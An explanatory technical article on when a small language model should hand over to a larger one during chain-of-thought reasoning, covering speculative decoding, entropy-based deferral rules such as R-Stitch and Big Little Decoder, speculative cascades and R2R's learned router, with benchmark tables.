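# When a small language model should hand over to a large one in mid-reasoning

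## How two models write one chain of reasoning

Language models do better on hard questions when they write out their working before the answer. For a competition mathematics problem, this chain of reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), each of which takes computation to produce. A large model reasons well but needs much more computation per token than a small model, which makes more mistakes. Researchers have therefore tried having the two models write one answer together. The small model writes most of the text, and the large model writes the few tokens or steps where the small one would make a mistake.

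The idea is plausible because the two models mostly agree. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, one with 1.5 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) and one with 32 billion. The small model predicted each next token in 7.6 million tokens of text that the large one had written, and its prediction differed on only 11 percent of them. Yet on AIME, a hard mathematics exam, the small model alone answered 12 percent of questions correctly and the large one 57 percent, with up to 32,000 tokens allowed per answer. A modest number of bad tokens seems to cause most of this gap. Whole-answer routing cannot target those tokens because it picks one model for the entire response before any of it is written.

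### Choosing the next token

A language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in a text. It appends one token and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It can always append the most probable token, which is called greedy choice, or it can sample, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, with a temperature setting that controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) point out in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* that greedy choice is sampling from a distribution in which every token but the top one has probability zero, so the same formulas cover both.

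A model computes its next token from the trace (the reasoning text written so far), whether or not it wrote that text itself. Two models can therefore alternate within one trace without any change to either. If they split text into tokens differently, the trace must be converted between their token formats. Most schemes avoid this by pairing a small and a large model that share a tokenizer.

### Reading, writing and the cache

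Models read much faster than they write. A model processes existing text in parallel, in a phase called prefill. It writes one token at a time, in a phase called decoding. *Lossless but Not Free* (Chordiya, 2026) explains why decoding is slow for a single user: each step loads essentially all of the model's weights from memory to produce one token, so the processor spends most of its time waiting. Prefill loads the same weights once for a whole stretch of text.

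Both phases rely on the key-value cache. The model processes each token using information from earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention. Every layer computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value. For each later token, the model uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens matter, then takes information from those tokens' values. The keys and values do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them in the cache instead of recomputing them.

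The cache takes up a lot of memory. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives its size in bytes as 2 × L × H × D × S × b, where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel units of attention), D the length of each vector, S the number of tokens and b the bytes per number. For a model built like Llama 3.1 70B, that is 320 kibibytes per token, or about 5 gibibytes for a trace of 16,000 tokens.

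A second model cannot use this cache directly. Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *KVShareArena*, note that different weights produce different keys and values for the same text, even when two models have the same architecture and tokenizer. A small and a large model usually also differ in layers and vector sizes, so one model's cache would not fit the other. *A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* (2026) proposes translating one model's cache into a form the other can use. In the usual handoff schemes, the models instead exchange text, and each builds its own cache by reading what the other wrote.

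### One handoff from start to finish

A handoff passes control over the reasoning trace from one model to the other. For example, the small model reads a question of 100 tokens and writes 400 tokens of reasoning. At each token, a deferral rule uses a signal to determine which model writes next, and here it lets the small model continue. *R-Stitch* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy as the signal, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are.

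The rule triggers a handoff at the 401st token. R-Stitch discards the small model's candidate and has the large model generate that token instead. The large model has not processed any of the text yet, so it must process all 500 tokens, which makes this handoff slower than any later one. But this pass also produces the large model's probabilities for the next token, so it can generate that token without a separate decoding step.

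If control returns to the small model, it reads the new token, adds it to its cache and continues. If the rule fires again, say, 60 tokens later, the large model reads only the tokens written since its last turn, because it still has its cache of the earlier text. Chen and colleagues call this partial prefill. In ordinary multi-turn chat, the same operation is called append prefill, as in *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026).

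*TokenRouter* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a serving system for such schemes that reduces the exchange between the models to three operations. "Route" picks the model for the next token, "send" transmits the tokens that the other model does not yet have, and "receive" adds them to that model's copy of the text. While the large model works, the system pauses the small model's side of the request and keeps its cache, so resuming takes little more work than appending a token. Standard serving software treats every return as a new request and repeats the bookkeeping.

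The large model reads the small model's 400 tokens but does not edit them. If the small model made a mistake at token 200 and the rule did not catch it, the mistake is still in the trace when the large model takes over. The large model then has to build on the mistake or correct it in the text it adds.

### The general form of a deferral rule

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding*, write every rule of this kind in one line. Let q be the small model's distribution over the next token, p the large model's, and v any token. The combined system then writes v with probability

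π(v) = (1 − r)·q(v) + r·p(v)

where r is 0 or 1 depending on the text so far. With r = 0 the small model writes, and with r = 1 the large one does. Because r takes no value in between, the formula describes a switch and not a blend. (Blends exist too: *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) adds together the raw scores of two models at each token.)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "12" and "14". The small model gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the large model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. One rule sets r = 1, which hands the token to the large model, whenever the small model's top probability falls below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the small model chooses the token and writes "12" six times in ten. Raising the threshold to 0.7 gives the choice to the large model, which writes "12" three times in ten.

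According to Narasimhan and colleagues, the ideal r for a single token hands over exactly when the small model's expected loss exceeds the large model's by more than a fixed penalty for the call. A working system can't compute either loss, because that takes the true distribution of the next token, which nobody has. Each model's confidence can stand in for its loss, but the large model's confidence is available only after running the large model, which the rule is meant to avoid.

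They tested this substitute anyway, as an oracle, on translation and summarization with small and large versions of Google's T5 model. When both methods handed over the same share of tokens, it gave clearly better output than the simple threshold on the small model's confidence. So the threshold can be improved on, and a rule that could predict the large model's behavior without running it would be useful.

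Even the oracle's objective is incomplete, if not wrong, for reasoning. It scores one token with the preceding text held fixed, and so ignores how that token affects the rest of the chain. A poor choice of word may change nothing that follows, while a wrong sign in an equation, even one written with confidence, can make the final answer wrong.

### How speculative decoding differs

The best-known way of pairing a small and a large model is speculative decoding, which Leviathan and colleagues introduced to speed up the large model without changing its output distribution. The small model drafts a few tokens, for example five, and the large model computes its own probabilities at each position in one parallel pass. The algorithm accepts a drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), where p is the large model's distribution and q is the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards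 the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the distribution proportional to max(0, p − q). If it accepts all five tokens, it adds a sixth from the same large-model pass.

In the toy case, the small model drafts "12" with probability 0.6 and the large model accepts it with probability 0.3/0.6, or one half, so the output is an accepted "12" with probability 0.3. The small model drafts "14" with probability 0.4, and the large model always accepts it. In the remaining 0.3 of cases, the large model rejects "12" and always replaces it with "14", which brings the probability of "14" to 0.7. These probabilities equal the large model's own, and the same arithmetic works for any pair of distributions. Under greedy choice, the large model simply accepts the draft if it matches its own top token.

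To keep this guarantee, the large model must check every draft, and it rejects harmless differences along with harmful ones. In R2R, Fu and colleagues give the example of a draft that says "let us" where the large model would have written "let's". Either wording leads to the same answer, but strict checking treats the difference as an error and throws away the tokens drafted after it. Chen and colleagues found that speculative decoding with a 1.5-billion-parameter drafter and a 7-billion-parameter checker ran slower than the checker alone on many individual questions from AMC, a set of mathematics competition problems.

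A handoff scheme gives up the guarantee that the output will match what the large model would have written, so that the large model can leave most of the text unchecked. The output will differ, but the hope is that the answers will be about as good. They might occasionally be better, since the small model is sometimes right where the large one is wrong.

A token-by-token handoff can be slower than speculative decoding, because each call to the large model yields one token, whereas a call in speculative decoding can settle several. Narasimhan and colleagues tested both methods using a 77-million-parameter T5 to help match the quality of an 800-million-parameter one. Handing over on low confidence ran 1.03 times as fast as the large model alone on English–German translation and 0.93 times as fast on the summarization set XSum. A relaxed form of speculative decoding ran 1.61 and 1.10 times as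 fast. The models were old and small, the outputs were short, and the handoff trigger was crude. Still, a handoff scheme has to call the large model rarely, or for long enough stretches, to save time.

A middle ground is to relax the rule for accepting drafted tokens. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (Sharma, 2026) analyzes rules that accept a drafted token if the large model's probability for it is close enough to its probability for the most likely token. Narasimhan and colleagues go further and run a deferral rule inside the parallel check, so the rule can use the large model's probabilities as well as the small model's. Both approaches reduce rejections, but the large model still processes every draft as it arrives.

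### Three choices

Handoff schemes differ on who decides, how much they hand over, and whether control returns.

A formula, a trained network or one of the two models can decide when to hand over. R-Stitch compares entropy with a fixed threshold. R2R uses a router, a separate network of 56 million parameters, to estimate from the small model's internal signals whether its next token would change the course of the reasoning. In *RelayLLM* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the small model learns to write a command that calls the large one. The large model can also judge, as in speculative decoding, but it has to read the text first. Deciding on the small model's side takes little compute, but the decision is poorly informed because it relies on the weaker model, or on signals from it, to recognize that model's own mistakes.

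R2R hands over one token at a time. On AIME, its large model wrote 12.4 percent of an average 18,400 tokens, or roughly 2,300 separate handoffs per answer. RelayLLM's command sets how many tokens the large model should write, and R-Stitch lets the large model continue until its own entropy drops. Other schemes work in steps, each a stretch of the trace that makes one move in the argument. *FutureBridge* (2026) describes two of these, SpecReason and SpecCoT, which accept or reject a whole unit of reasoning. Longer handovers mean fewer switches, but the large model also writes easy tokens that the small one would have got right.

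In all the schemes just named, control can return to the small model. In a takeover, the large model writes everything after the switch. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) studies one-way switches in software agents, where one model takes the early actions and another finishes the task. The switch comes after a preset number of actions, regardless of the state of the work. A takeover requires only one good decision, and the small model never has to continue reasoning it could not have produced. But it also gives up any further savings, so an early takeover is hardly cheaper than using the large model from the start.

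### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on these schemes comes from six tests. The scores below, in percent correct, show the gap between a small and a large model working alone. Huang and colleagues measured the scores for the four mathematics tests, using Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and extended reasoning mode switched off. The scores for the other two tests come from the R2R experiments of Fu and colleagues, who used the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek models with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

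| Benchmark | Contents | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 82.6 | 93.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 high-school competition problems | 74.6 | 83.2 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad-level problems | 43.1 | 56.9 |
| AIME (2024) | American Invitational Mathematics Examination; whole-number answers | 12.1 | 24.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions with four options | 8 | 46 |
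| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming-contest problems | 9 | 45 |

A year of AIME has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes a single-run score by over three points. The small DeepSeek model's 8 percent on GPQA-Diamond is well below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Its responses there averaged about 28,000 tokens against a limit of 32,000, which suggests that many hit the limit before reaching an answer. In such a test, a large model may help partly by getting the small one to finish.

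## Handing over when the small model is uncertain

The simplest deferral rule calls the large model whenever the small one is unsure of its next token. The small model computes its next-token probabilities anyway, so the rule needs no training and no work from the large model until the handover. In R-Stitch, Chen and colleagues found that computing the entropy of those probabilities took 0.028 milliseconds per token, or 127 milliseconds in a 62-second answer on AIME.

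Other measures of uncertainty require far more computation. Semantic entropy, for instance, measures how much several complete sampled answers disagree in meaning. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) tested it for whole-answer routing between models of 1 and 12 billion parameters. The small model had to write ten complete answers before the system could decide where to send the question. At the best setting, the system cost 39 percent more than sending every question to the large model.

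### Entropy and top-token probability

The top-token probability is the probability of the model's most likely next token. Entropy uses the whole distribution. For tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log V, when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely.

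Both measures depend only on how the probability is spread, not on what the tokens mean. For example, a hypothetical rule might hand over when the entropy is above 0.5 nats. If the small model gives "so" a probability of 0.50, "thus" 0.45 and "but" 0.05, the entropy is about 0.86 nats. The rule hands over to the large model, although "so" and "thus" would continue the argument in the same way. If the small model has written "17 × 6 = 10" and gives "4" a probability of 0.97 as the last digit, "2" 0.02 and "8" 0.01, the entropy is only about 0.15 nats. The rule doesn't hand over, and the small model writes 104 instead of the correct product, 102.

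The handoff at "so" is a needless call, and the lack of one at "4" is a missed call. Any threshold on top-token probability between 0.50 and 0.97 produces the same two errors.

### Evidence that errors and uncertainty go together

The rule can still work well if such cases are exceptions. Chen and colleagues studied AMC questions that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered correctly and a 1.5-billion-parameter model did not. They looked for the first small-model token that turned the large model's answer from right to wrong, which they called a harmful token. The text just before these tokens had higher entropy than the traces as a whole.

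Two studies of single models link higher entropy to reasoning errors. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found sharp rises in entropy where reasoning first went wrong, and higher entropy in the invalid stretches that followed. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) examined tasks that chain up to 50 reasoning steps. In four models, including Qwen3-8B, entropy at the critical positions was higher in wrong outputs than in right ones. In Fu and colleagues' R2R data, tokens that changed the course of the reasoning also had higher entropy, with a mean 3.8 times that of the rest.

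Uncertain tokens are also rare enough for the rule to be efficient. Only 10.65 percent of the small model's tokens on AMC had an entropy above 0.1, and most had an entropy of zero. On all four benchmarks that Chen and colleagues plotted, their entropy rule gave better accuracy for the time spent than random switching between the same models.

### Big Little Decoder

The approach goes back to *Speculative Decoding with Big Little Decoder* (2023), which combined a confidence trigger with a later check. Under its fallback policy, the small model writes until the probability of its most likely token drops below a threshold. The large model then writes the next token.

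When a fallback occurs, the large model has to process the small model's text, which also produces the large model's probabilities for every earlier position. The rollback policy uses these to find the earliest token to which the large model gives too low a probability. It deletes that token and everything after it, then puts the large model's choice in its place. This can undo a mistake that the small model made confidently, but only once a later token triggers a fallback.

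The experiments tested translation and summarization with small and large versions of T5 and mT5, the large versions being about 20 times the size of the small ones. On an NVIDIA T4 processor handling one request at a time, the system averaged 1.50 times the speed of the large model alone, with almost no loss of quality. Removing rollback lowered quality at every speed. Handing over after a fixed number of tokens, instead of when the small model's confidence was low, also lowered quality.

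The 2023 paper already described both errors. A small model can be overconfident in wrong predictions. One model may also write "writing is hard" where the other would write "writing is difficult", which causes a rollback that gains nothing. Fine-tuning the small model on the large one's outputs reduced such disagreements and raised the average speedup to 1.61.

### R-Stitch

R-Stitch applies a confidence trigger to long reasoning and drops the rollback check. It divides entropy by log V, so that the result runs from 0 to 1, and compares it with a single threshold, τ, for both models:

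1. The small model starts. If its normalized entropy is at or below τ, its token stands.
2. If the entropy is above τ, R-Stitch discards the token and the large model writes that position instead.
3. The large model keeps writing as long as its own entropy is above τ.
4. When the large model's entropy falls to τ or below, control returns to the small model.

The serving system TokenRouter implements the same symmetric switch.

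The thresholds are strict. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, about the size that Qwen-based models use, a τ of 0.02 corresponds to 0.24 nats and a τ of 0.001 to 0.012 nats. The wrong digit in the invented example, at 0.15 nats, would pass at 0.02 but trigger a handoff at 0.001. But lowering τ from 0.02 to 0.001 also raised the large-model share from 33 to 50 percent on the MATH benchmark with a 7-billion-parameter large model.

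A learned variant, R-Stitch+, adds a router that acts only on uncertain tokens. When entropy exceeds τ, the router uses the current model's internal state to decide whether the small model may continue after all. Chen and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

R = r − λ · r · L

where r is the reward for a correct final answer, L the estimated time in milliseconds and λ equals 0.000005. If r is 1 for a correct answer, one that takes 60 seconds loses 0.3 of its reward. A wrong answer earns nothing however fast it is, so the router cannot profit from speed alone. It can learn to avoid needless calls, but it can't prevent missed ones, because tokens below the threshold never reach it.

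The table gives results for one request at a time on an NVIDIA A100, with a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer. The small model was always L1-1.5B-Short, which its developers trained to keep its reasoning short. The large models were Alibaba's QwQ-32B and two models that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 reasoning model. Chen and colleagues could not train R-Stitch+ for the largest of these because of memory limits.

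| Large model | Setting | MATH, % correct | MATH, seconds | OlympiadBench, % correct | OlympiadBench, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Small model alone | 73.6 | 4.6 | 36.9 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Alone | 90.8 | 50.1 | 58.7 | 208.8 |
| | τ = 0.001 | 91.0 | 38.3 | 60.2 | 201.1 |
| | τ = 0.02 | 88.6 | 22.6 | 58.7 | 110.0 |
| | R-Stitch+ | 88.6 | 16.0 | 59.1 | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek 14B | Alone | 88.6 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 316.1 |
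| | τ = 0.001 | 89.4 | 39.8 | 61.1 | 290.2 |
| | τ = 0.02 | 87.8 | 22.6 | 54.2 | 108.6 |
| | R-Stitch+ | 89.6 | 33.7 | 59.1 | 121.4 |
| QwQ-32B | Alone | 94.0 | 249.9 | 67.7 | 722.8 |
| | τ = 0.001 | 94.0 | 172.1 | 66.1 | 654.2 |
| | τ = 0.02 | 90.6 | 80.2 | 61.2 | 358.9 |

In theory, speculative decoding leaves accuracy unchanged, so any change in scores under it gives a rough idea of the noise. In the same experiments, scores on these two benchmarks changed by at most 1.5 points. On AIME, which has 30 problems, they changed by as much as 13, so AIME results are weak evidence of small differences between settings.

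At a τ of 0.02, the pairs ran about two to three times as fast as the large model alone. On OlympiadBench, accuracy did not fall with the 7B model, but it fell by 5.8 points with the 14B and 6.5 with QwQ-32B. The strict threshold roughly preserved accuracy on that benchmark but saved at most a tenth of the time. R-Stitch+ offered the best compromise between speed and accuracy for the two pairs that were tested with it.

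Which method scores higher also depends on the output limit. With 8,000 tokens instead of 16,000, QwQ-32B alone scored 50.7 percent on OlympiadBench and R-Stitch at 0.02 scored 53.8 percent, which reverses their order in the table. Chen and colleagues attribute such gains to shorter traces, which reach an answer before the limit cuts them off.

Shorter traces also explain much of the speed. On MATH, R-Stitch at 0.02 took 16.6 milliseconds per token, compared with about 14.8 for the 7B model alone, and finished sooner only because it wrote 1,360 tokens instead of 3,382. When Chen and colleagues replaced L1-1.5B-Short with a small model from the same DeepSeek family as the large one, the speedup with the 7B model disappeared on MATH. With an 8,000-token limit, the pair took 40.6 seconds and the large model alone took 38.3, though the pair's accuracy was still 3.2 points higher. With the 14B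 model, the pair took 35.4 seconds, compared with 41.7 for the large model alone.

R-Stitch was nevertheless faster than Eagle-3, a form of speculative decoding with a specially trained drafter, on MATH with Qwen3-8B and a 16,000-token limit. Eagle-3 reduced the time from 65.1 to 40.6 seconds, and R-Stitch at 0.001 reduced it to 29.2. Accuracy was 94.4 percent for Qwen3-8B alone, 95.6 for Eagle-3 and 94.8 for R-Stitch.

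### Comparing both models

A threshold on the small model's confidence doesn't account for whether the large model would do better. Suppose the small model's top-token probability is 0.60 at two points in a trace, while the large model's is 0.62 at the first and 0.95 at the second. The threshold treats both points the same, but calling the large model is likely to be worth the extra compute only at the second.

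Sometimes the small model is more trustworthy than the large one. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compared whole answers from its small model with those of Google's Gemma 4 31B on 1,218 prompts. Only the small model was right on 100 of them, and only the large one on 37. Most systems pair a weaker model with a clearly stronger one, so the balance will usually differ, but a sensible handover rule has to allow for cases where only the small model is right.

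Narasimhan and colleagues set out several rules that take the large model into account. In the table, q is again the small model's distribution and p the large model's, and α is an adjustable number that sets how readily the rule hands over. "Max" means the highest probability in a distribution.

| Rule | Condition for using the large model |
|---|---|
| Chow | max q < 1 − α |
| Diff | max q < max p − α |
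| OPT | max q < max p − α · D(p, q) |
| Token | for a drafted token v: p(v) < (1 − α) · max p |

Chow's rule, from 1970, is the ordinary confidence threshold that Big Little Decoder uses for its fallback. Diff, the oracle described earlier, compares the two models' confidence. Plain turn-taking cannot use it because the large model would have to run at every token.

Drafting and checking, as in speculative decoding, makes the comparison practical because the large model processes a whole draft in one parallel pass. At each position, the rule sets a target distribution π. Under Chow, Diff and OPT, π is the small model's distribution q if its choice may stand, and the large model's distribution p otherwise. The system accepts or replaces drafted tokens using the formulas of speculative decoding, with π in place of p. Where π equals q, it accepts every drafted token, so harmless disagreements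 no longer cut the draft short. Narasimhan and colleagues call the result a speculative cascade.

In this arrangement, choosing the large model's distribution takes extra time only if it leads to a rejection. The probability of a rejection is D(p, q), the sum of p − q over all tokens where p is larger. OPT therefore scales its penalty for deferring by D, which is near zero when the two distributions are almost the same. The more they differ, the larger the large model's advantage in confidence must be before OPT defers to it.

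Diff can still accept a confident mistake because it compares only the two models' highest probabilities. Suppose that in the multiplication example the large model gives the correct digit "2" a probability of 0.98 and the wrong "4" only 0.01. The small model's highest probability is 0.97, so Diff with an α of 0.05 keeps the small model's distribution, and "4" will probably remain. The Token rule rejects "4" because the large model gives it a much lower probability than "2". The rule can also accept a synonym. If the large model gives "thus" 0.50 and "so" 0.45, an α of 0.2 sets the threshold at 0.40, and "so" passes.

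Narasimhan and colleagues ran all four rules as speculative cascades, which isolates the value of the comparison. The table shows the speedup over the large model at equal quality for T5 models with 77 million and 800 million parameters.

| Rule | English–German translation | XSum summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Chow | 1.43 | 1.04 |
| Diff | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| OPT | 1.95 | 1.17 |
| Token | 1.85 | 1.18 |

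They also paired Gemma models of 2 and 27 billion parameters on eight tasks, including grade-school mathematics and programming. On all but one, the Token rule matched the large model's quality with fewer rejections than the other methods they compared. None of these tasks involved the very long traces of current reasoning models.

The relaxed acceptance rules that Sharma analyzed in 2026 follow the same idea as the Token rule. Other later work on reasoning returned to using signals from one model at a time. R-Stitch uses the entropy of whichever model is writing, and *GlimpRouter* (2026) uses the entropy of the first token of each step. With these methods, the large model doesn't have to check every draft, but they can miss a confident mistake because they don't compare the two models.

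### How common are needless calls?

High entropy often falls on words that connect one part of an argument to the next, as *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, measured how much of the uncertainty comes from such words. They listed 71 connectives, added formatting tokens, and split the entropy at each position into three parts:

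H = H(s) + s · H₁ + (1 − s) · H₂

Here s is the probability that the next token is on the list. H(s) is the uncertainty about whether the next token is on the list, H₁ is the uncertainty about which listed token comes next, and H₂ is the uncertainty about which unlisted token comes next. In the invented example, "so", "thus" and "but" are all connectives, so s is 1 and all 0.86 nats of uncertainty are in H₁.

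They applied this to the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy in solutions to GSM8K and MATH-500 problems. Connectives and formatting caused the high entropy for 26 to 41 percent of these tokens in models trained on mathematics or distilled from a reasoning model, and for 19 to 24 percent in other Qwen2.5 models. Handoff schemes for mathematics mostly use small models of the first kind.

That share doesn't measure how many calls are needless. Replacing "so" with "but" can change the direction of an argument, and Papamichalis and Ruane found a strong statistical link between the connective and the first content word after it. In a distilled reasoning model, the link measured 0.81 nats, more than the information in a fair coin toss. Grammar may explain some of this link, but clearly not every choice of connective is harmless. The measure also counts a choice between synonyms such as "hard"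 and "difficult" as content, although a call to make that choice is needless.

R-Stitch+ gives a more practical estimate, since its router can cancel calls the entropy rule would have made. Chen and colleagues trained it at a τ of 0.001. Compared with plain R-Stitch at that threshold, it cut the tokens written by the 7B model on MATH from 1,136 to 278 per answer, while accuracy fell from 91.0 to 88.6 percent. On OlympiadBench it more than halved the time and lowered accuracy by about one point. Most calls at the strict threshold therefore made little difference to the answer, though some did matter.

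### How common are missed calls?

In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested small models of at most 1 billion parameters on five question-answering benchmarks. Mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and benchmark, whether the answers were right or wrong. If that held for reasoning traces, an entropy trigger would almost never fire.

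There are good reasons to doubt that it does. The answers were often a single letter or word, and each combination had only 20 to 50 questions. The figures also conflict. In one example, a model answered "D" with a reported entropy of zero, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. A model that puts nearly all its probability on "D" would almost never give such varied answers, so the recorded entropy probably does not describe the distribution the samples came from.

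For long reasoning, the evidence is less direct. According to *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), low-entropy tokens are typically word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. Most carry out a step the model has already settled on, but some are overconfident hallucinations, and the study does not report how many. Digits and signs are parts of formulas, so entropy is often low where one wrong token does the most damage.

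Chen and colleagues found that entropy is higher on average in the text leading up to harmful tokens, but this does not settle the matter either. The objection concerns the share of harmful tokens that fall below the threshold, which can be large even when the average is high.

Their programming results suggest that it is not negligible. The large 7B model averaged 61.2 percent accuracy on three code benchmarks alone and 61.1 percent with speculative decoding, so noise was low. R-Stitch scored 58.0 percent at a τ of 0.001 and 49.7 percent at 0.01. At the looser setting, the small model kept control only where its top-token probability was at least about 97 percent, yet the pair still lost more than 11 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results to this small model's less reliable code. Its tendency toward short answers may explain part of the loss, but many of the errors were probably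 in tokens it wrote with near certainty.

Lowering the threshold catches more of these mistakes but also causes more needless calls to the large model. It can't separate a wrong digit that the small model gives 97 percent probability from a right one with the same probability, because the two have the same entropy. Telling them apart requires the large model's probabilities or a signal that contains more information than the spread of the small model's probabilities.

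## Handing over where the two models would diverge

R2R (Fu et al.) bases the handoff on how a token affects the reasoning after it, rather than on the small model's confidence. A small-model token is divergent if it changes the meaning, logic or conclusion of the sentence the large model would have written. Other differences are neutral. A rule that hands over only at divergent tokens would not hand over when the small model gives "so" and "thus" similar probabilities, but it would at a wrong digit in the answer to 17 × 6, even if the small model gave that digit a high probability.

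A token's effect shows only in the text that follows, which does not yet exist at the point where a handover would happen. R2R therefore works in two stages. A compute-heavy procedure labels tokens in advance, and a lightweight router then learns to predict the labels from what the small model has computed so far.

### Labeling the tokens

Fu and colleagues illustrate the labeling with the problem 9999² − 9998 × 1000. The large model's answer begins "Let's think step by step. 9999² is hard, rewrite it". The procedure then has three steps:

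1. The small model reads this text in one parallel pass, which gives its own prediction at every position. It differs from the large model twice. It would have written "Let us" for "Let's", and "9999² is 99" for "9999² is hard".
2. The large model continues from each differing token to the end of the sentence. After "Let us" it writes "think about it step by step". After "9999² is 99" it writes "9801", so the sentence becomes "9999² is 999801".
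3. A third model, the verifier, compares each new sentence with the original. It labels the first difference neutral and the second divergent.

The correct value of 9999² is 99,980,001, which also begins with 99, so the small model's token was not itself wrong. But it meant the sentence had to state the square immediately, and in the example even the large model then gets the square wrong. A rule that checked only for false digits would have accepted the token.

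In symbols, let a be the small model's most probable next token and b the large model's. Let A be the text that results when the large model continues after a, and B the text when it continues after b. The verifier V gives 1 if the two texts are equally good and 0 if they are not. The labels are then

- small model, if a = b or V(A, B) = 1
- large model, if a ≠ b and V(A, B) = 0

If every continuation runs to the end of the answer, this rule guarantees that the mixed trace is as good as the large model's own, because at every point in the trace the large model could still finish as well as it would have alone. This is true before the first token, and each added token keeps it true. A small-model token is kept only if the large model can still finish equally well after it, and a large-model token follows the large model's own continuation. After the last token, the trace is the finished answer,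 so it is as good as the one the large model would have produced alone.

Full continuations take too much compute for large amounts of data. The training traces averaged about 3,600 tokens, and the models differed at about 815,000 positions, so continuing from each one to the end would probably have taken more than a billion tokens. Fu and colleagues stopped each continuation at the end of the sentence and produced all the labels in about 2.3 days on eight A800 processors. Stopping there also makes the router's task easier, since a small network can hardly predict how one token will affect an answer thousands of tokens later.

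If the comparison between the two models stops early, a difference labelled neutral is no longer guaranteed to be harmless. Suppose the small model calls a new quantity n where the large model would have called it k. The sentence means the same either way, so a verifier would reasonably label the difference neutral. But if n already stands for something else, the trace may go wrong a page later.

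### How many tokens diverge

The labels come from 2,094 questions in three subjects.

| Subject | Questions | Tokens | Different, % | Divergent, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 587 | 2.9 million | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Programming | 698 | 3.2 million | 10.3 | 4.7 |
| Question answering | 735 | 1.4 million | 20.2 | 9.7 |
| All | 2,094 | 7.6 million | 10.8 | 4.9 |

By this standard, slightly more than half of the differences were neutral, so about half of the rejections in greedy speculative decoding on such text would not improve the output. Divergent tokens were more than three times as common in question answering as in mathematics, which suggests that a handoff scheme would save less computation in question answering.

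Divergent tokens had a mean entropy of 1.70, against 0.45 for all other tokens, so entropy is a useful clue. But divergent tokens are so rare that an entropy threshold still produces many needless calls to the large model. If half of the divergent tokens and a tenth of the others were above the threshold, it would miss the other half of the divergent tokens, and about four in five calls would be needless.

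### Testing the labels before training a router

Fu and colleagues first checked whether sentence-level labels were good enough to preserve accuracy. They applied the labeling live, as an oracle, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier. The test used the 17 problems from AIME 2024 that the large model had solved within 8,000 tokens. The mixed traces solved 16 of them, and the large model wrote only about 3 percent of the tokens. (The first version of the paper, from May 2025, attributes the 3 percent to the small model, a slip that the final version corrects. The figure agrees with the 2.8 percent of divergent tokens in the mathematics labels.)

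This is good evidence that a few tokens can account for most of the gap between two models. The small model wrote 97 percent of the text on problems from an exam where it answers about one question in eight correctly on its own. But the test was favorable, because the large model was already known to solve all 17 problems in fairly short traces. Following its reasoning closely was therefore almost bound to work.

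The result also depended on the verifier, which had more than twice as many parameters as the large model. With two weaker verifiers, the mixed traces solved 12 and 11 of the 17 problems. Judging whether a difference matters is evidently not trivial, and the verifier's mistakes end up in the labels used to train the router.

### The router

The oracle saves nothing, because it runs the large model at every token and the verifier at every difference. The router replaces both with a network of 56 million parameters. Each time the small model proposes a token, the router takes three inputs:

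- the small model's 100 highest scores for the next token, from which its probabilities follow
- a vector that identifies the proposed token
- the small model's internal state in its last layer

The scores show how uncertain the small model is. The token's identity also helps, since rare tokens are more often divergent, perhaps because the small model had few examples of them in training. The internal state carries information about the meaning of the text so far. The router combines the three and outputs a probability that the token is divergent. If that probability is above a threshold, the large model immediately writes the token at that position instead.

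Since only 4.9 percent of the labels are divergent, a router that never called the large model would be right 95 percent of the time. To avoid training such a router, Fu and colleagues give errors on the rarer class more weight. They then choose the threshold that produces the large-model share they want.

The small model's internal state might also reveal some of the confident mistakes that entropy misses. *RankGuide* (2026) found that small models fail when they are overconfident as well as when they are uncertain, so it adds features of the small model's internal states to entropy.

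On AIME, the trained router used the large model for 12.4 percent of tokens, about four times the oracle's share. If about 3 percent of tokens on such problems are divergent, at least three-quarters of the router's calls to the large model were unnecessary by R2R's own standard.

That estimate assumes that divergent tokens are as common in a mixed trace as in the large model's own text, but they may well be more common. All the training labels come from text the large model wrote. In use, the router works on text that is mostly the small model's, including any mistakes the router missed, and the training data contain no examples of how to proceed after such a mistake.

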